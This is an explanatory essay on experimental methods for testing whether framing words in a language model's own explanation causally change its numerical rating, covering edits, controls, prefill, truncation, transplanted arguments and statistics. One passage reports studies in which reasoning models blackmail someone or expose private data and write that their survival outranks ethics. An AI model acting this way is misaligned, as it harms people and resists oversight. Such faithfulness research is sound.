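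Asking for an explanation can also change a model's answer in ways that have little to do with the explanation's wording. Ge and colleagues asked models to choose between two gambles and give no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a short mathematical one. The type of request affected choices in all the models, though less in reasoning models than in conversational ones. Asking for one sentence typically brought choices closest to those that maximise expected winnings.

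Framing words can influence the rating even when there is no order effect. Suppose a model calls the drug "dangerous" in half of its explanations and "manageable" in the other half, and using "dangerous" instead of "manageable" raises the mean rating from 3 to 4. The explanation-first mean is then 3.5. If the model also averages 3.5 when it rates first, the two orders have the same mean, even though swapping the word changes the mean rating by one point. Only an experiment that keeps the explanation first and changes the framing word can detect this effect, whether or not the model had internally settled on a number before writing.

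## Changing only the framing words

An experimenter can measure the effect of a framing word by changing it in an explanation the model has already written, then having the model give its rating again. No published experiment appears to have done exactly this with a model's own explanation and numerical rating. In similar experiments, researchers have edited single steps of a model's reasoning, rewritten whole texts to change their tone, and swapped a model's earlier "yes" for a "no". The procedure below borrows from these experiments, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

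### The edit, step by step

The experimenter writes down the keywords and their replacements before seeing how any edit affects a rating. Otherwise it is too easy to keep only the words that happened to change the rating. A small pilot on inputs excluded from the main experiment shows which loaded words the model writes.

Each keyword needs an opposite and a neutral word. For "dangerous" in the drug example, these could be "manageable" and "medical". The opposite must be compatible with the facts. "Harmless" would contradict six liver injuries, and the rating might then change because the explanation no longer makes sense. Loaded words that also convey facts should not be used as keywords. Doctors use "severe" as a clinical grade, so changing "severe liver injury" to "mild liver injury" alters the evidence. The scale's own labels should also be excluded, because if 5 means "extreme", a model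 that calls the risk extreme has nearly given its rating.

The model then explains each input and rates it, several times per input. The experimenter saves the raw text, cuts it off just before the digit and makes the replacements with a program. The program should adjust articles, turning "an alarming" into "a manageable", and skip phrases such as "not dangerous", where a swap would shift the framing the wrong way.

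The next step is to check that each keyword edit changed the framing and kept every stated fact. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which concerns models that score responses, uses a language model for a similar check. The checking model compares the original response with the modified one and passes the edit only if the target attribute has clearly improved and everything else stayed the same. A person should also read some of the edits that passed, without seeing the ratings, because the checking model can make mistakes.

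Finally, the experimenter forces the original and the edited text in turn and reads the expected rating after each. The difference between the two ratings is the coupling for that edit. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) does the opposite experiment, keeping the response fixed, changing the prompt and comparing the next-token probabilities. It found that a suggestion in the prompt could change how a model framed its justification even when the model never mentioned the suggestion. The prompt must therefore be identical in every version of a keyword experiment.

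The main analysis should keep the text after the framing word unchanged, so that it measures the effect of the word alone. Letting the model rewrite that text would also capture what the word leads the model to say. For example, a model that has just written "manageable" may go on to mention that most patients recovered. This broader effect is worth knowing, but it combines the effect of the word with the effect of newly mentioned facts.

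### Controls

Any edit might change the rating a little, so the experimenter also needs edits that leave the framing unchanged. The table shows a full set of edits for the sentences "two of them needed hospital care" and "This is a dangerous treatment".

| Version | Change | What a shift in the rating would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | None; force the same text again | Noise in the measurement |
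| Irrelevant word | "needed" becomes "required" | Sensitivity to any edit |
| Synonym | "dangerous" becomes "hazardous" | Sensitivity to the exact word |
| Neutral | "dangerous" becomes "medical" | An effect of removing the framing |
| Opposite | "dangerous" becomes "manageable" | An effect of reversing the framing |

If the interface returns token probabilities, the unedited version should give almost the same expected rating every time. Sampled digits vary more, and running the unedited version twice shows by how much. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) used a repeat run like this to test whether model judges follow the meaning of a scoring rubric or its numbers. It renumbered the score levels but kept their definitions, and counted a fall in agreement as a violation only if it exceeded the disagreement between two identical runs by more than 0.02. *C2-Faith* (2026), which tested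 whether judges notice faulty reasoning steps, ran each judge again with the original step in place to measure how often judges reported an error that wasn't there.

Control edits should be about as large as keyword edits, but size is hard to define. Changing "needed" to "required" and changing "dangerous" to "manageable" each replace one word, but the second alters the meaning much more. In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) had a language model rate how strong each edit was. This worked better than measures that use embeddings (numerical representations of a text's meaning) or token probabilities. They conclude that comparisons are fair only within one type of edit. A keyword swap should therefore be compared with another word swap and not with, say, a deleted sentence. Some difference in strength will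 remain, because changing the framing also changes the meaning.

Edits should also go in both directions. Suppose that replacing "dangerous" with "manageable" lowers the rating by 0.30, and the reverse replacement, in explanations that originally said "manageable", raises it by 0.20. If the framing effect has the same size f in both directions, and any edit also shifts the rating by c, then −f + c = −0.30 and f + c = 0.20, so f = 0.25 and c = −0.05. An experimenter who only softened explanations would have overestimated the framing effect by 0.05.

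### Which interfaces allow forced continuation

Forced continuation is easiest with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Anyone with the hardware can run these models, control the whole context and read every token probability. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used four recent open-weight models that accept a supplied beginning to their reasoning: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking. The study could not test the leading proprietary models because their interfaces do not accept a supplied beginning.

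Some proprietary interfaces let users supply the beginning of the visible response, but support is shrinking. Anthropic's API reference calls this feature "prefill". If the last message in a request has the assistant's role, the model continues from that text. Models that don't support prefill return an error instead. Claude 4.6 and later versions don't support it, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), Agno's release notes for software that connects to these models.

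Older Claude models accept prefill, but not with extended thinking, in which the model reasons before responding. According to Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, which sets out these conditions, the supplied text also cannot end in a space. The forced explanation would therefore end in "Risk:", and the model would supply both the space and the digit.

When prefill is unavailable, the experimenter can put the edited explanation into the conversation as a finished response and add a user message such as "Now give the rating." Agno's software automatically adds a trailing user message when a model does not accept prefill, so a researcher could use this design without noticing.

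The extra turn changes what the experiment measures, because the rating now responds to a new request, which may prompt the model to reconsider. The markers between turns also add tokens that an ordinary response doesn't contain. A reasoning model can reason again after the edited explanation and before the digit, which could either weaken or strengthen the word's effect. The experimenter can still compare edited with unedited explanations if both use the extra turn, but the measured coupling is for the two-turn format. Running both formats on an open model would show how much they differ for that model.

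### Edited text the model would not have written

If the model would almost never write the edited explanation itself, the rating that follows may be poor evidence of its normal ratings. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of this problem in scenarios where a reasoning model may blackmail someone or expose private information. The researchers inserted sentences into the model's reasoning that might deter it, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences written by hand, or taken from other models or other runs of the same model, had little effect on how often the model went ahead. The researchers also had the model generate many sentences at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and some stopped the behaviour entirely.

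Plausibility may not explain the whole gap, because the generated sentences were also worded differently from the handwritten ones. The immediate effects were closer together than the final outcomes. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of handwritten insertions and 11.4% of generated ones had no effect on the text just after them. The model's plan shifted after 64.7% of handwritten insertions and 67.4% of generated ones. Even so, if a clumsy keyword edit leaves the rating unchanged, the clumsiness may be the reason.

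Models seem poor at noticing edits to their reasoning, which is some reassurance. Napa and colleagues warned models that someone might have modified their reasoning on science and maths problems, and the models detected changes only modestly more often than chance. When asked which single step had been paraphrased, every model had an accuracy in the low single digits. They were much better at locating an inserted step that was irrelevant to the problem (42.5% to 89.5%). A one-word swap is more like the paraphrase than the irrelevant step, but a model that cannot report an edit may still give different probabilities after it.

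The experimenter can check how natural a replacement word is by looking at the probability the model assigns it. After "This is a", the model might give "dangerous" a probability of 0.30, "manageable" 0.05 and "benign" 0.0001. It would write "manageable" in about one of every 20 explanations that reach this point, so forcing that word produces fairly ordinary text, while forcing "benign" produces much stranger text. Reporting the coupling separately for probable and improbable replacements would show whether unnatural wording affects the result.

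### Rewriting twice

A language model can make smoother edits than a program, especially when several keywords have to change together, but it tends to change other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) presents a remedy developed for studying reward models, which score responses and help to train other models. When the researchers used GPT-4o to change one attribute of a text, such as its sentiment, it also corrected typos without being told to. Comparing the original with the rewrite would therefore measure the combined effect of changing the sentiment and correcting the typos.

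Their solution is to rewrite the text twice, first to reverse the attribute and then to restore it, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. Let R be the score, y a text that has the attribute, and Re(y, 0) and Re(y, 1) its rewrites without and with the attribute. The estimated effect for that text is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

Neither rewrite has typos, so correcting them doesn't affect the difference. For texts that start without the attribute, the order is reversed. Averaging over all texts gives the overall effect.

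Reber and colleagues tested this in a case where they knew the answer, because a film review's first letter should not affect its score. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, which raised the score to −5.6, and then rewrote that version to begin with a vowel, which left the score at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the researchers added typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

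For the drug, a rewriter would turn the "dangerous" explanation into a reassuring one, then make that version alarming again. The experimenter would force the model to use each rewrite as its explanation and compare the ratings. The simple protocol doesn't need the second rewrite because a program that replaces a single word makes few unintended changes.

The proof that the errors cancel assumes that unintended changes are equally likely whether the rewrite makes an explanation milder or harsher. A rewriter that adds "most patients recovered" only when making an explanation milder would violate this. The proof also assumes that unintended changes add to the score without altering the attribute's effect. Unnatural wording could violate this second assumption. If the model gives less weight to any explanation it would not have written, the framing effect will be too small in both rewrites,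 and taking their difference will not correct this.

Reber and colleagues also estimate separate effects for texts that originally had the attribute and texts that did not, because the two can differ substantially. Keyword effects could differ in the same way. The model may have used "dangerous" for worse trial reports than "manageable", and the word may affect the rating more for one kind of report than for the other.

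### Sampling instead of editing

The experimenter can avoid editing explanations by sampling many for the same input and comparing the ratings that follow those with and without the keyword. Suppose a model writes 500 explanations of the same drug report, and its mean rating is 4.1 when it uses "dangerous" and 3.7 when it doesn't. The other words also vary between explanations, so they could account for some or all of the difference.

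The whole gap could come from those other words. For example, 80% of the explanations with "dangerous" might mention hospital care, compared with 40% of the rest. If mentioning hospital care raises the rating by one point, the expected gap is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points, even if "dangerous" has no effect. Comparing only explanations that mention the same facts would help, but nobody can match them on every word.

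Comparing keywords across different inputs provides even weaker evidence. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) examined how often model judges mentioned sources or citations when they preferred a response with citations and when they declared a tie. Judges sometimes mentioned citations in ties too, so a judge can notice a feature without that feature deciding the verdict. The paper treats these counts as supporting evidence, not causal proof.

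Macar and colleagues used a more informative form of sampling to study how Qwen3-8B screens job applications. For each version of a CV, they generated 500 reasoning texts, then had the model continue once from every sentence. They grouped similar sentences and calculated each group's effect as the average of

P(yes | text up to and including the sentence) − P(yes | text before the sentence)

where "yes" means offering an interview. Among the most common sentences that strongly lowered this probability were ones describing the candidate as overqualified. Because the text before the sentence is the same in both terms, earlier words cannot account for the difference. The sentence itself still contains facts as well as framing. A keyword study could use edits to isolate the word, and this kind of sampling to check that explanations with that framing also have higher ratings when the model writes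 them unprompted.

The same researchers found that a stated reason can have very little effect. In the blackmail scenario, models sometimes wrote that their own survival took priority over ethics. When the researchers resampled the reasoning until this idea was gone, the model's final choice barely changed. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

### A one-token experiment

The nearest published measurement to a keyword edit changes one token in a model's earlier answer. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, gave 22 open-weight models pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess physically demanding?" Armstrong inserted either Yes or No as the model's first answer and measured how this affected its next one. The experiment used 3,600 question pairs about 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. An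 automatic check confirmed that the two versions of each conversation differed in exactly one token. Armstrong defines coupling as

coupling = log-odds of Yes after an inserted Yes − log-odds of Yes after an inserted No

A positive value means that the first answer shifts the next one in the same direction. For a rating from 1 to 5, an experimenter could use the log-odds of a 4 or 5 in the same way.

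The inserted answer changed the probability of Yes by 0.06 to 0.22 on average in 21 of the models, and by 0.71 in the smallest Qwen3 model. The direction varied a lot, but in 15 of the 22 models fewer than half the pairs had positive coupling, so an inserted Yes usually made the next Yes less likely. This can be sensible, since answering Yes to whether a tomato is a fruit is some reason to answer No to whether it is a vegetable.

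Coupling also depends on the system prompt, not just on the content of the questions. For one version of Qwen3-4B, 12% of pairs had positive coupling when the system prompt described the model as an adult taking a survey, compared with 81% when it described the model as a helpful assistant. A framing word could likewise raise the rating under one system prompt and lower it under another, so the experimenter should test with the system prompt the model will be used with.

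Armstrong traced the inserted answer's influence to the model's activations at that answer. The difference between the activations for Yes and for No defines a direction, and the model uses the activations along this direction to compute later tokens. In the Qwen models, this information stayed at the answer token for roughly the first 35% to 65% of the layers. In the Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, it began to spread to later tokens after 15% to 30% of the layers.

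A single direction, shared across topics, accounted for most of the effect. Removing it across a band of layers left at most 17% of the coupling in every model, while removing a random direction left at least 75% in the instruction-tuned models (those further trained to follow instructions). Whether the coupling was positive or negative depended mainly on how this direction affected the answer to the second question, and little on how strongly the first answer was represented along it.

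An inserted Yes or No is an explicit judgement, while "dangerous" only implies one. The questions were also binary and came in separate turns, and Armstrong notes that graded answers, or answers the model generated itself, may behave differently. The experiment shows that one token in a model's own earlier output can shift a later judgement, but we can infer little from it about how far an adjective would move a rating.

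### A worked analysis

As a made-up example, suppose an experimenter has 50 drug reports with four explanations each, and edits every explanation in two ways, once by replacing the keyword with its opposite and once with a control edit. The keyword edit lowers the expected rating by 0.30 on average, and the control edit lowers it by 0.05. The estimated framing effect is −0.30 − (−0.05) = −0.25 scale points.

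The 200 explanations are not 200 independent pieces of evidence, because four explanations of the same report have much in common. If the model is undecided between a 3 and a 4 for that report, a keyword may move the rating after all four. The standard error therefore has to treat each report as a cluster. With equal numbers of explanations, a simple way to do this is to calculate the keyword shift minus the control shift for each explanation, then average the four results for each report. That leaves 50 numbers. If their standard deviation is 0.42, the standard error is 0.42 / √50 = 0.06, and the 95% interval is

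−0.25 ± 1.96 × 0.06, or −0.37 to −0.13

The interval excludes zero, so the data support a framing effect, though its size remains uncertain by a factor of almost three.

Treating the explanations as independent would make the result look more precise than it is. If the shifts for explanations of the same report have a correlation of 0.5, assuming independence gives a standard error of 0.038 and an interval from −0.32 to −0.18. The correlation also limits how much precision improves with more explanations of each report. With 100 per report instead of four, the correct standard error would fall only from 0.06 to 0.054. Using 200 reports with one explanation each would lower it to 0.038 without using more explanations than the original design.

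Another option is the cluster bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random samples of whole reports, drawn with replacement. Armstrong used it with 1,000 samples of the activities, foods, animals and social groups. Neither method accounts for the choice of keywords. If most of the edits involve "dangerous", the estimate of −0.25 mostly reflects the effect of that one word.

### Ratings near the end of the scale

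If a model's expected rating is already 4.9 out of 5, a more alarming word can raise it by at most 0.1 points, while a milder one can lower it much more. The two effects may therefore look unequal even if the model is equally sensitive to both kinds of word. *Arguments that Alter Minds* offers a related explanation for why ratings moved towards the middle when models were given arguments on both sides. Arguments in favour may keep ratings away from the bottom of the scale, and arguments against may keep them away from the top.

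Including inputs with middling ratings helps. The experimenter should choose them from a separate run, because sampled ratings that are middling by chance will tend to move when the model rates the inputs again, even without an edit. Reporting log-odds as well helps with near-certain answers, which may be common. In about two-thirds of Armstrong's test pairs from instruction-tuned models, the model gave its answer to the second question a probability of at least 0.99 when it saw that question alone.

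### Testing many keywords

If an experimenter tests 20 keywords separately at the 5% level and none has an effect, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. *C2-Faith* used this correction when comparing pairs of judges. The estimate of −0.25 in the worked example is more than four standard errors from zero, so it would pass the stricter threshold, which requires about three.

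A simpler approach is to name one main result in advance, such as the average effect over all the keywords, and treat the results for single words as exploratory. The experimenter could also look for influential keywords in half the inputs and test only those keywords on the other half. Armstrong did this with layers and directions, reporting results for activities, foods, animals and social groups that were not used to choose them.

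### When the edit makes no clear difference

A non-significant result may mean that the word has no effect, or that the experiment was too small to detect one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports a result of this kind, from a preregistered test of whether differences in how harshly models mark essays would change their ranking as judges. Correcting for harshness moved several judges by one place, but random corrections produced larger changes. The researchers concluded only that they "could not demonstrate" an effect on the rankings, so there may still be one.

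To support a claim of no meaningful effect, the experimenter should also fix an equivalence margin in advance, which is the largest shift that would be too small to matter. A margin of 0.10 scale points, for instance, is how much the mean would change if one response in ten moved by a full point. In the usual test, the effect counts as negligible if the whole 90% confidence interval for the shift lies between −0.10 and +0.10. The interval is 90% because the test combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

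Suppose the estimated framing effect is −0.04 with a standard error of 0.06. The 90% interval is −0.04 ± 1.645 × 0.06, or −0.14 to 0.06. It includes zero but extends beyond the margin, so the result is inconclusive. With the same estimate from about nine times as many reports, the standard error would be 0.02 and the interval −0.07 to −0.01. The experimenter could then conclude the effect is smaller than the margin, although it is probably not exactly zero.

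Even a precise null result for one keyword can mislead if the explanation makes the same point elsewhere. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports an experiment that deleted or paraphrased one step of a model's reasoning at a time. In the vast majority of cases this had no meaningful effect, which the paper attributes to redundancy, since the model could still recover the answer from the other steps. An explanation that calls a drug "dangerous", "alarming" and "worrying" may be redundant in the same way. Replacing "dangerous" alone might change the rating by only −0.02, while replacing all three words changes it by −0.30. The experimenter should therefore also test a version that replaces every framing keyword at once.

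## Rewriting, removing or replacing the whole explanation

Replacing every framing keyword in an explanation leaves its facts, their order and its length unchanged, so even if the rating stays the same, it could still depend on any of these. Rewriting, removing or replacing the whole explanation can test that, but each method changes several things at once.

| Intervention | Drug example | What a shift in the rating suggests | What else could cause the shift |
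|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the tone | Rewrite the whole explanation to sound milder | The presentation of the facts matters | The rewriter added or dropped facts |
| Deleting or truncating | Keep only the first sentence | The missing text matters | The explanation is short or unfinished |
| Inserting false content | Change six liver injuries to sixty | The model uses facts stated in the explanation | The explanation contradicts the report |
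| Transplanting | Insert the explanation of another drug | The rating follows the explanation as well as the report | The explanation doesn't fit the report |

### Changing the tone

The most direct test on models' own explanations is in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?* (Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek, 2025), a study of automatic evaluation for natural language generation (NLG). Three open models, Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B, graded machine-written texts. Each model first listed the errors it found, giving the location, a comment on what was wrong and a severity from 1 (slight) to 5 (critical). It then gave an overall score on five levels from "Unacceptable" to "Excellent". Because the error list came first, it could influence the score.

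The texts came from three datasets. HANNA has 1,056 short stories, which the models graded for coherence, relevance and complexity. SummEval has news summaries from 16 systems, graded for factual consistency, relevance and coherence. QAGS has 474 news summaries, graded only for factual consistency.

The researchers raised or lowered the severity of every listed error by one or two levels. They changed the numbers, had a language model rewrite the comments to sound more or less severe, or did both. They then held the edited list fixed and had the evaluator generate a new score. The table gives the percentage of scores that changed after two-level edits.

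| Model and dataset | Numbers lowered | Wording softened | Both | Numbers raised | Wording hardened | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, HANNA | 35 | 59 | 93 | 22 | 20 | 26 |
| Gemma, HANNA | 29 | 34 | 65 | 49 | 19 | 55 |
| Qwen, HANNA | 21 | 56 | 83 | 57 | 19 | 75 |
| Nemotron, SummEval | 22 | 39 | 56 | 28 | 44 | 61 |
| Gemma, SummEval | 48 | 47 | 86 | 68 | 60 | 79 |
| Qwen, SummEval | 31 | 40 | 55 | 51 | 33 | 68 |
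| Nemotron, QAGS | 21 | 29 | 43 | 21 | 29 | 44 |
| Gemma, QAGS | 28 | 32 | 56 | 60 | 23 | 59 |
| Qwen, QAGS | 42 | 19 | 54 | 28 | 8 | 36 |

The explanations clearly affect the scores. When the researchers made both the numbers and the wording milder, 93% of Nemotron's story scores changed. Making both harsher changed only 26%. Part of that gap may be because a story that already has the lowest score cannot go lower.

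### Wording against severity numbers

Terentowicz and colleagues conclude that the models often disregard the severity numbers and respond more to how severe the comments sound. Their results support this for edits that make the comments milder. Softening the wording changed more scores than lowering the numbers in 15 of 18 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and two sizes of edit.

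The claim mostly fails for harsher edits. Raising the numbers changed more scores than hardening the wording did in 11 of 18 comparisons, including all six for Gemma and Qwen at two levels. Averaged over the nine rows of the table, harsher numbers changed 43% of scores and harsher wording changed 28%. Milder numbers changed 31% and milder wording changed 39%.

Nemotron fits the claim best, since wording had the larger effect in 11 of its 12 comparisons. The charts in the body of the paper all show Nemotron, which may be why the conclusion reads as more general than it is. The percentages count any change in score, whatever its size or direction. Raising a number by two may not be as strong an edit as a rewrite meant to sound two levels worse.

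The rewrites also changed the content of the comments, not just their tone. In one published example, Gemma's original comment was that a sentence in a story "lacks clarity and smooth transition". The harsher version said instead that the sentence introduced "a factually inconsistent detail". The rewriting prompt probably caused this, because its sample comments were about factual consistency in summaries, even when the task was to judge the coherence of a story. A milder rewrite of another comment mentioned an "alien civilization", although the story was about American ships arriving in England.

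So the wording columns mix tone with content. Rewriting twice, as Reber and colleagues do, wouldn't fully separate the two if the rewriter introduces factual errors mainly when asked to sound harsher.

### Scores that might have changed anyway

Terentowicz and colleagues do not report what happens when a model regenerates its score from an unedited error list. They also do not give the sampling temperature, so random variation may account for some of the changes. A repeated run like the one in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* would have been an easy control.

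The results put a rough limit on the noise, because random variation alone should not change many more scores than the least effective edit did. For each model and dataset, that edit changed between 6% and 18% of scores. The 93% is therefore far too large to be noise, but Nemotron's result of 22% against 20% for harsher edits to stories is too close to show whether numbers or wording matter more.

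Noise could also explain a result that surprised the researchers. For about 10% of the texts with the best score, making every error one level milder lowered the score, and making them two levels milder restored it. A text with the best score can only move down, so a random change would make it look as if the edit had lowered the score, and the next run would usually return to the best score. The pattern appeared with all three kinds of edit, so it may be real, but confirming that would require a run with the original list.

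### Deleting and truncating

Deleting part of an explanation tests whether the rating depends on that part. Terentowicz and colleagues removed errors from the lists. The results they present as representative are Nemotron's scores for the factual consistency of SummEval summaries with two to four listed errors, and removing all but one error changed only 32% to 37% of those scores. In other tests, removing two errors changed 7% of Nemotron's scores on HANNA and 80% of Gemma's on QAGS. The QAGS figure may be high because the lists were short and removing two errors often left none.

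*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) is the usual reference for truncating step-by-step reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question in eight multiple-choice tests, truncated each sample after each sentence in turn, and asked a 175-billion-parameter model for its answer each time. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after all of them, the later sentences probably did not determine it.

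The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three tests of mostly school-level science. The model didn't need the reasoning on the science tests, since it scored 96% on the easiest one with or without it. Rating a drug from a short report is probably closer to the science questions, because the model can read the six liver injuries in the report without writing them down first.

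An explanation can also change answers without improving them. On a test of logical reasoning, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, but cutting the reasoning short changed more answers than on any other test except algebra. A framing word could likewise change a rating without making it more accurate.

*LIFT* (2025), which trains models to give more faithful reasoning, measures truncation with probabilities. For an answer a, a question q and reasoning steps r₁ to rₙ, the effect of removing step i and everything after it is

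log p(a | q, r₁, …, rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the model gives a rating of 4 a probability of 0.70 after the full explanation and 0.35 after the first sentence alone. The drop in log probability is log(0.70 / 0.35) = 0.69. It helps to report the expected rating too, because this drop is the same whether the lost probability goes to 3 or to 5.

The position of a cut can matter as much as the text it removes. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) cut reasoning at steps expected to be essential and found that they mattered less than steps cut as controls. The difference was 0.161 against random cuts but only 0.046 against cuts two steps away, so most of the apparent effect came from where the steps tended to occur. An experimenter who deletes the sentence containing "dangerous" should likewise compare the result with that of deleting a nearby sentence.

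A related problem arises when the model continues writing after the cut. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, looked for "breakthroughs" in the reasoning of two small models on maths problems. The standard method cuts the reasoning at various points, lets the model continue from each for a fixed number of tokens, and looks for the first point from which it usually succeeds. But the model may succeed from that point only because the remaining work now fits the token limit. Bulut therefore also had the models start from scratch with the same total number of tokens. In only 1 of 178 combinations of problem and model, the earlier reasoning provided something that a fresh start could not.

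Continuing from the earlier text still beat restarting in all nine cases where the token totals matched exactly. Restarting with more tokens usually reached the same result, so the earlier text mostly reduced the number of tokens needed. For ratings, the equivalent control is a set of explanations written from scratch. If the model's ratings average 4.0 both when it continues from a particular first sentence and when it starts again, the sentence hasn't changed the average final rating, even if deleting it and forcing an immediate rating would change the result.

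### Inserting false content

Adding a false statement is a stronger test than removing a statement because it pushes towards a particular answer. Lanham and colleagues had a language model insert a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, then let the original model continue from there. In one example, "24% of those" became "20% of those", and the final answer changed to match.

The researchers summarised both tests with a measure that is roughly the share of answers that change, averaged over the positions of the edit. Inserting mistakes had a larger effect than truncating the reasoning on all eight tasks, such as algebra (0.52 against 0.44) and easy science (0.07 against 0.02). When reasoning is missing, the model can still work from the question, whereas false reasoning gives it information that conflicts with the question. But the model also wrote new text after each mistake, so some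 of the extra changes could be due to chance.

Two other edits ruled out simpler explanations. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit did not come from extra computing time. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so the benefit did not depend on the exact phrasing. The paraphrasing result is only weak evidence about framing words, because a paraphrase should preserve meaning, and replacing "dangerous" with "manageable" would change it.

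For ratings, the most extreme false statement is the "critical error" that Terentowicz and colleagues added to the lists. It covered the whole text, had maximum severity, and carried the comment that it "completely compromises the quality of this text on the selected aspect". The error changed a minority of story scores: 19% for Nemotron, 22% for Gemma and 44% for Qwen. Summary scores changed more often, with 50% to 71% of them changing on SummEval and 24% to 51% on QAGS.

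Terentowicz and colleagues count this as evidence that the explanations are unfaithful, but the added comment names no actual fault. A careful human marker who found it in their own handwriting would probably reread the story, find no fault and keep the mark. The models may have done something similar.

A more informative false statement would be specific and checkable. In the drug example, an experimenter could change "six of the 200 patients" to "sixty of the 200 patients" in the explanation and leave the report unchanged. If the rating rises from 4 to 5, the model took the figure at least partly from the explanation. This tests the use of facts, but it provides little evidence about whether the word "dangerous" would affect the rating if the number stayed at six.

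### Supplying an explanation from elsewhere

Transplants replace the explanation with text written for another purpose, by another model, or about another case. *Arguments that Alter Minds* is the clearest example with numerical ratings. The researchers took 100 multiple-choice questions from two common-sense tests, one about social situations and one about general knowledge, and kept the correct answer and one wrong answer for each. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each of these answers. Seventeen language models and a group of people then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table shows the change in mean rating compared with no argument.

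| Raters and test | Argument for | Argument against | Both arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, social | +0.10 | −0.94 | −0.35 |
| OpenAI models, social | +0.57 | −1.22 | −0.22 |
| Other models, social | +0.62 | −0.77 | −0.05 |
| People, general | 0.00 | −0.76 | −0.41 |
| OpenAI models, general | +0.64 | −1.25 | −0.15 |
| Other models, general | +0.61 | −0.84 | −0.03 |

Arguments against an answer affected its rating more than arguments for it, and the limits of the scale don't seem to explain the difference. Without any argument, the OpenAI models rated correct answers to the social questions about 4.0 and wrong ones about 2.3. Arguments against lowered the ratings of correct answers by 1.70, while arguments for raised the ratings of wrong ones by only 0.88, though both had nearly three points of room to move.

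People differed from the models in one respect. An argument for a correct answer raised the models' ratings but lowered people's, by 0.26 on the social questions and 0.44 on the general ones. *Arguments that Alter Minds* suggests that arguing for something obvious makes readers wonder whether it really is obvious.

We should expect much smaller shifts from a model's own explanations. These arguments were in the prompt, where a model may treat them as information it has been asked to consider. They also gave reasons, not just a tone. For example, one question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the argument against "bedroom" was that many people share theirs.

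Most importantly, GPT-4o wrote each argument on request, regardless of the rater's own assessment of the answer. A model that explains its own rating usually writes something that fits its reading of the input. Supplied arguments therefore show how far text can move the rating, but not how often the model's own explanations would do so. Suppose a model's own explanation supports an answer 95% of the time and opposes it 5% of the time, and its mean rating is 4.5 after a supporting explanation and 2.5 after an opposing one. Swapping one for the other moves the rating by two points, but the model's ordinary mean is 0.95 × 4.5 + 0.05 × 2.5 = 4.4, only 0.1 lower than if it always wrote a supporting explanation.

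Supplied explanations also mislead models when there is an image to check. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked them to rate the answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". Without an explanation, the models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers. Adding a plain justification lowered this to 29.7%. The models also rejected fewer correct answers, so the explanations made them more likely to accept answers in general, without clearly improving their ability to tell right from wrong.

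In one control, empty explanations, which had the usual form but no content about the question, moved the verdicts slightly towards rejection. In the other, explanations borrowed from another question in the same field moved all 14 models towards rejection, and the models rejected correct answers 30.7 percentage points more often. The increase in acceptance therefore depended on text that supported the particular answer. When a model had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", a plausible explanation led it to accept the answer 36% to 39% of the time, compared with 10% for an empty one.

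In the same study, researchers wrote explanations using 41 persuasion techniques and had three language models rate how rhetorical each technique was. The ratings did not correlate with how much the explanations lowered rejection. Threats lowered it by 15.2 points, and dense information lowered it by 14.4. Stronger rhetoric thus added little once an explanation supported the answer. But all the explanations supported the same conclusion, whereas replacing a loaded word such as "dangerous" with "manageable" changes which conclusion the text favours.

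The effect of adding an explanation depends on the model. The open models became about 20 points less likely to reject wrong answers, and four of the six proprietary models became 4 to 13 points less likely. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, became more likely to reject them.

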